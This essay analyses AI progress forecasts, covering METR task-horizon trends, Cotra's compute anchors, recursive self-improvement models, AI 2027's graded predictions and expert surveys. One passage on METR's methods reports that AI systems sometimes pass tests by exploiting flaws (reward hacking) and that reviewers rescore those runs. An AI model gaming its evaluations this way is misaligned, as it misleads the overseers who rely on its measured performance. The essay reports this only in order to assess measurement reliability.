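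These doubling rates can be roughly checked against past releases. Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten months after o3, which had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 4.9 hours, and doubling every four months to about 10.4 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. This favours the faster rate, but the interval around METR's estimate extends down to 5.3 hours, METR changed its tasks in between, and o3 was already above the long-run trend.

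In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks by around mid-2029, with an 80% interval only about two years wide. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which the interval left out. In terms of Farmer and Lafond's formula, the interval roughly covers the error in the estimated drift but not future shocks.

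The formula gives a rough idea of how much wider the forecast range should be. METR's first series spanned six years, the same as the retailer's price record, so the typical error five years ahead is about 3*K*. Nobody has measured *K* for task horizons, but Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that progressed faster also had larger shocks. If task horizons followed the same pattern, *K* would be about 0.9 at seven months per doubling, and a five-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 16. The forecast of 380-fold growth would then become a range from about 20-fold to 6,000-fold. This estimate applies a relationship found in the prices of chemicals and computer parts to something that has improved faster than any of them. Still, it suggests that the 33,000-fold figure is less than two typical errors away from the 380-fold one, so both could come from the same trend.

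### When the tasks run out

METR developed the task horizon partly because models approach the maximum score on ordinary benchmarks, as they did on MMLU. A measure in units of human time has no maximum, but METR can only measure it as far as its tasks allow. METR (2026) reported that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and concluded that it needed to build much longer ones. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had logged no further update by 6 October. The rival doubling times are therefore hardest to tell apart now, when their forecasts are diverging.

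Longer tasks take more working time to calibrate. For the original set, professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. Five people each attempting a single one-month task would take 835 hours, about a third as much.

AI systems also sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software to search for such runs, has several people review the suspicious ones and rescores them where necessary. Its estimate therefore depends partly on what the reviewers count as cheating. Their decisions matter more for long tasks, because there are few of them and each one has more effect on the estimate.

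### Several curves fit the same points

An exponential trend cannot continue forever, and a technology's progress often follows an S-curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises faster than an exponential. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

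The argument explains why METR does not fit an S-curve to its data, but it does not rule out a ceiling. Suppose the 50% task horizon is now 12 hours and will level off at 120. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, here a tenth, so a doubling time that began at 4 months would now be about 4.4 months. METR's estimates are not precise enough to detect that change. Yet over the next five years the task horizon would grow at most tenfold, whereas a constant 4-month doubling time would multiply it by about 33,000.

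Trends also accelerate. The fast doubling times come from models released since 2023 or 2024, and in the 2025 analysis, o3 was significantly above the trend line for the whole series. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also dates a speed-up to 2024 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because only seven frontier models had come out in 2024 and early 2025 when they did their analysis.

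The technology costs that Farmer and Lafond studied also had breaks in trend. They did not model these breaks, which contributed to the errors in their hindcasts, but they concluded that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That conclusion rests on many technologies taken together. A forecaster with a single series cannot average over its breaks, and needs some idea of what drives the trend. For instance, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links progress to the computing power that developers use for research. In its model, halving the growth of that computing power halves the growth of the task horizon.

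### What a score means for work

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, raises a different objection. It accepts that extending a steady line for a year or two often works, but argues that even if the line stayed perfectly straight, nobody would know which height on it corresponds to which ability in the world. For example, someone could accurately extend a chart of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and still have no idea how well the next model would play chess.

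The task horizon partly answers this because it is measured in hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone because that is about when a new employee begins to produce something of value. But hours on test tasks convert only loosely into hours on a job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, and the people it times have never seen the project before. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer two hours may therefore take an experienced colleague between 7 and 24 minutes. AI systems also did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

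Overstating useful ability may matter less to a forecast than it seems to. If the task horizon overstates it tenfold, and continues to do so, useful ability reaches a given level 3.3 doublings later than the horizon does. That is a delay of just under two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 13 months if it doubles every four. Kwa and colleagues make a similar argument. They tested whether AI was also improving more slowly on messier tasks and found similar trends for messier and less messy ones. The argument works for software, where a trend has been measured. It doesn't extend to work outside the test, and METR expects task horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

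### Abilities with no trend yet

For many jobs, there is no trend to extend because AI systems cannot yet do the work. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to forecast progress on tasks that AI already does with some competence. On other tasks, he argues, it makes forecasters underestimate change, because they imagine only better and cheaper versions of today's systems. He reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table includes no programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well wherever a programmer could write out the rules, but deep learning soon produced systems that did many things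 nobody could write rules for.

Erdil applies the same criticism to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks that AI cannot yet perform.

Erdil's examples are past failures that he picked with hindsight, as people pick Hinton and Hut, and they show the direction of the error but not its size. Forecasters have also expected new abilities too early, as Ford and Musk did with driving. Still, the retailer faces the problem he describes. Erdil notes that robotics has no good benchmark, and that if it had one, today's systems would score so badly that a straight line through their results might not reach the top for decades or centuries. He does not believe that date, because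 benchmark scores rarely move in straight lines. The retailer can extend the price trend for a robot arm and attach a tested margin of error, but it has no comparable series for whether the arm can pick a bag of oranges out of a full bin. For such tasks, Erdil would start with the resources that a human brain uses and estimate when AI developers will have enough computing power, data and good algorithms to match it.

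## What do models of computing power and AI research add?

The idea of starting from the human brain, which Erdil proposes, is older than any of the benchmarks. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain in 1988 and predicted human-level machines by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Forecasters have since added budgets, algorithms and AI's own contribution to AI research, turning the comparison into models of what causes progress.

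A trend line shows how fast something is growing but not why. By modeling the causes, a forecaster can estimate what would happen if chips ran short or researchers got better tools, but she has to put a number on every cause, including several that nobody has measured.

### Biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

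Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative model would take, so she made six estimates from biology and gave each a weight. A summary by Epoch AI lists the medians, which all assume the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | Computation that training must match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network's, if it can tell within minutes whether a change has helped | 10³² | 15% |
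| Genome | A network's with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network's, if that takes it minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network's, if that takes it weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems' since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

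Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Her probability of a transformative model by a given year is the chance that developers can afford the required computation by then. She estimated this at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and rounded her median to 2050.

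A rough calculation shows how the forecast date depends on the growth rate. The medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 factors of ten above GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that Cotra expected *effective compute* (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, developers would cover the distance in about 21 years, which gives 2041. Her own median was later, partly because she expected growth to slow. Using Epoch AI's data, John Crox found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, which gives 2031.

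Most of the difference came from algorithms, which became about 200% more efficient each year, while Cotra had assumed about 30%. Her main source was a paper on image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She slowed that rate because she expected algorithms to improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on a transformative one. Instead, they improved faster on the hard tasks at the frontier, where researchers had not yet found the easy gains. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

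Cotra's critics mostly attacked the anchors, which mattered much less than the growth rate. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by only one year. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping the central anchor and dropping the rest barely changes the result. As in Farmer and Lafond's formula, the growth rate matters most at long range. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Her original spread was also too narrow, with less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now think most likely. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn attributed this to her using fixed values for uncertain growth rates.

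### When AI does part of the research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop. He divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up and produces better software and chips, which raise effective compute and let AI take over more tasks. Davidson's median date for AGI was 2040 according to the AI Futures Project and 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten. With Crox's newer figures, the same model gives 2030. GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, also includes the wider economy, where AI's output can pay for more computing power. With its median settings, it gives 2034.

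Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each gain is than the one before. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency this year, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Better algorithms also make AI a better researcher. If each doubling multiplies research output by 1.5, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes a year. The table shows what happens if AI adds less or more than that, with the same number of human researchers and chips.

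| Research output after each doubling | Length of five successive doublings, in months | Total | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as high | 12, 14, 17, 21, 25 | 89 months | 0.74 |
| 1.5 times as high | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months | 1.00 |
| 1.875 times as high | 12, 10, 8, 6, 5 | 40 months | 1.32 |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last. The total time never exceeds 60 months, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after five years. That is impossible, so something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop this pattern first.

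The last column follows Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, who define the strength of the loop as

strength = *a* + *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the percentage by which the yearly gain in efficiency rises when efficiency is 1% higher, apart from any help from AI. A 1% gain in efficiency also makes AI *c*% more capable, and a 1% more capable AI raises the yearly gain by *b*%. For efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate, the yearly gain must grow as fast as efficiency does, so the threshold for *a* + *b* × *c* is 1. In my example *a* is 0.42, and *b* × *c* is 0.32, 0.58 or 0.91. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors *a* is well below 1, so without AI's help growth slows unless firms keep adding researchers. The strength can also fall over time, because a faster researcher may have to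 wait for data, experiments or human judgment.

Using AI to speed up AI research can still change a great deal if developers keep buying chips, even when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Thomas Kwa built a deliberately cautious model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If AI instantly does a share *f* of the work, people can concentrate on the rest and labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive, so automating 99% makes it a hundred times as productive. But experiments also need computing power, and with Kwa's settings a hundredfold gain in labour makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. His median date for 99% automation is still 2032, because computing power and staff keep growing. He built the model in about 15 hours and calls its settings educated guesses.

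### How far one or two guesses move the date

The most detailed model of this kind has 33 parameters and comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would value more than its whole coding staff. In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The third stage covers what happens once people are no longer needed. In the median run, if only research taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, as in the top row of my table. In 38% of the runs, the doublings get faster.

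The project dated the first stage by extending METR's task horizon and adjusting for automation and for slower growth in computing power and staff. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. According to METR, changing it alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that assuming steady doublings instead of ever faster ones made his date five years later, 2034. With steady doublings every four months, his date was 2030.

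A forecast depends as much on the model's structure as on its settings. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's April 2025 model. About two of those years came from giving early automation a smaller effect. The older model left out diminishing returns to research and had a bug in its estimate of how much AI would help before full automation. The forecasters write that these corrections changed their views more than new data did.

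New data then moved the dates closer again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the task horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

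In its next update, the AI Futures Project added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches about 20. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2 and that each doubling takes five months. Going from 2 to 20 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. I repeated the calculation for other values. He treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, and 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. The last column assumes that each doubling takes ten months instead of five.

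| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months | 89 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

Changing two numbers that people can debate today therefore moves the answer from under a year to more than seven years. The project's current dates also assume that developers work as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner who expects regulation or voluntary pauses should move the dates later.

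### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also compares the project's scenario, published in April 2025, with what happened. It estimates that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. AI's help to researchers was well behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start.

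Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the forecasters, who were grading their own predictions, had also dropped some old ones from the calculation, including their poor predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores.

Progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, so the predictions for that year were close to right. But they mostly test whether existing trends continued. The feedback loop takes effect later in the scenario, when AI systems automate research during 2027, and those predictions cannot be checked yet.

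### Has the loop taken hold?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure directly the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They calculated that it would sustain itself if every extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. Over 15 points, about a year's progress on the index, gains of 9% a point compound to make research 3.6 times as productive, while gains of 15% make it 8 times as productive. In a July note (METR, 2026), two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

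The 9% depends on the accuracy of the engineers' reports. Anthropic's surveys show a typical uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. But the earlier survey covered only some of the heaviest users of its coding agent, and the project that cites both figures suspects that staff overestimate their uplift. In a randomised METR trial with tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If engineers had only doubled their output over those 15 points, the 9% would fall to less than 5%.

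Laboratories also publish figures on the work that AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its staff moving from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about that report, says that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that each person produces eight times as much code. These figures measure the amount of code, which may or may not lead to more experiments. Even if programmers work twice as fast, research as a whole speeds up much less, because their experiments still wait for computing power.

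AI may also be making the easiest contributions first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common remark that AI agents contribute to frontier research but pick only low-hanging fruit. If so, the gains so far overstate what the same agents will add once the easy contributions run out. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish data that would help settle such questions, including the share of technical advances that AI makes and how laboratories divide their spending between people and computing.

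### Chips, power and money

All these dates depend on an assumed path for computing power. Kwa assumes it grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which yearly growth falls from about twofold towards 1.25-fold over the following decades. By my arithmetic, the slowdown has little effect at first. Computing power grows about 70-fold between 2026 and 2031, compared with 120-fold if the early rate had continued. By 2036 it has grown about 1,700-fold instead of 14,000-fold. A ten-year forecast is therefore much more exposed to shortages than a five-year one.

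The money for computing may run short before the decade ends. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, buying 2.6 times as much computing each year as the year before means roughly doubling the budget every year, to about 30 times its starting level after five years. Revenue would have to grow too. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that the revenue of leading AI companies was about $20 billion and growing about fourfold a year, which would take it to $100 trillion by the end of 2031. That is close to the output of the whole world economy, so unless AI does nearly all of the world's paid work by then, revenue growth has to slow within the period the retailer is planning for.

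Cunningham and colleagues also name electric power as a possible limit, and the AI Futures Project adds chip production and recruitment. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that growth in computing would start slowing around 2029. A chip shortage would slow progress in two ways, since developers use chips both to train models and to run the experiments that improve algorithms. However, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that capable AI throughout the economy could greatly boost production and other technologies, which would help to pay for more chips. That feedback is slower because it requires building power stations and factories.

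### Guesses written down

The blogger nostalgebraist criticized Cotra's report on the grounds that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two vague guesses. He was thinking mainly of the falling price of chips and mentioned algorithms only briefly, but his general point was right. The AI Futures Project agrees that data support only some of its model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It replies that everyone who forecasts AI is guessing, and that a model lets other people see and change the guesses.

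I think the reply is right about how such models improve. Crox could correct Cotra's forecast because Cotra had written down a rate of algorithmic progress and said how little she trusted it. Nobody could correct a bare forecast of "2050" that way. But the reply doesn't help a reader who sees only the median, and the forecasters also adjust the model's answer. Lifland used his judgment to move his December result from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes he had not found.

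Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. The project's three ways of dating the Automated Coder, from task horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the settings for all three, and they admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Davidson's model now gives 2030, but this only brings it into line with current opinion and does not confirm the model. Kwa doubts that anyone can test his model on past data at all, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test such models, as is done for climate and economic models.

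For the retailer, the larger gap is between AI research and robots, because a laboratory could automate most of its own research by 2032 while the robot arm still dropped oranges. The AI Futures Project's model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, and it leaves out the automation of hardware research and production. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, such as finding better algorithms, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs, and warn that the narrow ones could advance quickly without the broad ones.

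## How much do the judgments of experts, forecasting panels and markets tell?

Every model of AI research depends on settings that a few people chose by judgment. A more direct method is to ask many people when they expect AI to reach a given milestone. This is inexpensive and needs no theory of what drives AI, but the people who answer may know little more about the next ten years than the planner who asks them.

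### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series of such surveys. Since 2016 it has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

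The project asks for each date in two ways, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls fixed probabilities and fixed years. Some respondents are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and name the year by which they think the event is that likely. Others are given years and estimate the probabilities. The two methods should produce matching answers but often don't. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives an example from the 2016 survey, in which researchers were asked when AI would be able to sort images into new classes. Those who had to name a year saw an even chance by 2020, but those who were given the year 2026 also put the chance at even. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can shift the forecast date of human-level AI by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

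AI Impacts combines these answers into one forecast by fitting a smooth rising curve to each person's three points, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and is certain of it by 2060. A second gives 25% and 50% for the same years, and a third 5% and 15%. The averages are 40% and 55%, so the combined curve passes 50% in about 2053, a year that none of the three would have named. Because a single date hides this spread, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, recommends a chart that shades the middle half of the individual curves.

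AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that edition, gives the HLMI date for all four editions. The table also includes the year by which researchers saw an even chance that machines could do every occupation, and the numbers of respondents listed in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

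| Year of survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | All occupations | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) gives 13 years because it starts from 2060. Such a large revision in little more than a year suggests that researchers were not very confident in the old date. All the revisions have moved the date earlier, and a forecaster who expects to move it earlier again has a reason to do so now.

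The gap between the two dates is harder to explain. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labour comes later because it requires deployment as well as capability. But the question, as Alexander quotes it, is when "machines could be built" to do any occupation. That is about capability, and machines that can do every task can do every job. Alexander thinks most respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot, so a small change of wording could move their answers by decades. The occupation question also follows a series of questions about particular jobs, which may lead people to picture the obstacles in each. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey do not know why the gap, now 56 years, is so large.

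Some answers are less sensitive to wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked four versions of a question about the chance that AI causes something like human extinction. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other.

The share of invited researchers who replied to the AI Impacts survey fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates. But AI Impacts finds respondents through academic publications, and leading AI companies now publish less, so their staff are probably underrepresented. The 2024 answers also predate o3 and every later model that METR has tested.

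### How the researchers' milestones turned out

HLMI has not arrived, but many of the smaller milestones have. In 2023 Alexander graded researchers' forecasts for 32 such milestones, which AI Impacts had collected in 2016. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. They had correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

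The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and this time the forecasts were poor. By 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than forecast and none later, and eight of the nine had come before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance. The researchers did not expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although the program Pluribus had already beaten a champion in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that they had put four to ten years away. They were also hardly better than chance at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order.

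Alexander's explanation is that respondents give a number of years that sounds right instead of working out a date. They say three years for something easy, five to ten for something hard but possible, and fifty for something very hard. If so, the forecast dates should move later as time passes. Over the six years between the surveys, the date for the typical milestone did move three years later.

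The answers are also suspiciously round. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were for 2026, exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 median forecasts were exactly five years away and six exactly ten. The 15 forecasts for 2026 are the closest thing to a ten-year test of AI researchers' predictions. Six of the predicted milestones had been reached by 2022, four or five years early. Others, such as assembling any Lego set, had not been reached when Alexander graded the forecasts.

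Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found a similar pattern in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which collected 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when the prediction was made, which is soon enough to interest an audience but so far off that few people will check. The latest HLMI forecast, at 18 years, falls in that range. It could still be right, since any event that happens was once 18 years away, but a researcher with no information could have given the same answer.

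The largest recent miss was in mathematics. In 2016 researchers gave 2066 as the year they expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top journals, and in 2022 they gave 2037. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024 the median forecast for solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, though mathematicians may need several years to validate it. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

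### Who answers

People who build AI expect much more of it than other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's surveys of its own staff and of American adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

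Both groups saw about the same link between AI's effect on their own jobs and its effect on unemployment, so they disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become. The specialists whom Karger and colleagues questioned about the economy disagreed mostly about AI's effects. To understand why two forecasts disagree, a planner has to know which groups made them.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar divide in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company staff see systems before release, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also chose to work there, and many will profit if investors share their optimism.

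Todd's scoring of forecasts for the past 18 months gives the company leaders some support. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. A reader who stretched a leader's "six months" to between six and 18 months would have done well. But progress was fast over this period, so the test favours optimists.

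### The Delphi method

In an ordinary survey, people answer separately, so those who misread the question or overlook a fact don't learn of their mistake. A meeting can correct such mistakes, but people tend to defer to the most senior or most confident person in the room. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to avoid both problems. Participants anonymously submit their estimates and the reasons for them. The organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers and arguments, the participants revise their estimates, and the process repeats, usually for two or three rounds.

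For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a team at MIT asked 272 people who work on AI risk to rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the respondents judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning over a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They disagreed about which risks were most worrying, and only 27% put the most frequent choice, weapons and cyberattacks, among their top three.

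A Delphi study also records the panel's reasons and shows which disagreements remain after its members exchange arguments. A retailer could run a small one with its warehouse managers and a few robot engineers, and the first round would probably show that they had different robots in mind. But the method doesn't reward accuracy. A panel can also agree on a mistake, and its answer depends on who takes part. Of the 227 people in the MIT study who named an employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at leading AI companies, and a different group could have given different probabilities.

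### Steinhardt's forecasts and the Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters can be far off even when they are rewarded for accuracy. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters compete for prizes by predicting scores on AI benchmarks. They expected the best result on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from about 7% to about 13% by June 2022, less than a year away. It reached 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model scored about 68%.

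In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. They forecast alone, then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament thus combined scoring with the exchange of reasons used in the Delphi method.

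One of its questions was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this about a 2% chance and AI experts about 9%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

The tournament also asked about the causes of progress. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, put the tournament forecasters' answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. It resembles Cotra's model but estimates the computation that transformative AI needs from *scaling laws*, the measured relationship between a model's size and its performance, instead of from biology. Transformative AI here means that world output grows by more than 15% in a year.

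| | Epoch AI's own inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 62% to 350% | 23% to 58% | 41% to 70% |
| Resulting median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

The growth in spending affected the date most. If the cost of the largest training run started at $35 million and grew by 11% a year, it would reach about $65 million in 2030. Epoch AI's range of growth rates gives about $470 million to $5.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the 2023 figure was already higher than the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. Some forecasters had written that training costs seemed stuck at about $10 million, and that "the days of 'easy money' may be over". Todd reports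 that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year, so a largest run of $65 million in 2030 is no longer believable.

The forecasters' figures for algorithmic progress were also low compared with the roughly 200% a year that John Crox drew from Epoch AI's later data. But the tournament had asked only about the computation needed to classify images, the same narrow measure that misled Cotra, and several forecasters noted that nobody seemed to be working on it any more. Their answers may have been reasonable for image classifiers but a poor guide to language models.

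The forecasters did not believe the model's output. With the superforecasters' inputs, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. For the experts, the two figures were 65% and 16%. The forecasters may have had good reasons to doubt that computing power alone would make the economy grow at that rate. The gap between the two groups' direct estimates remained after months of argument.

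### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament forecasters stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects new forecasts at intervals from AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute also surveys the public.

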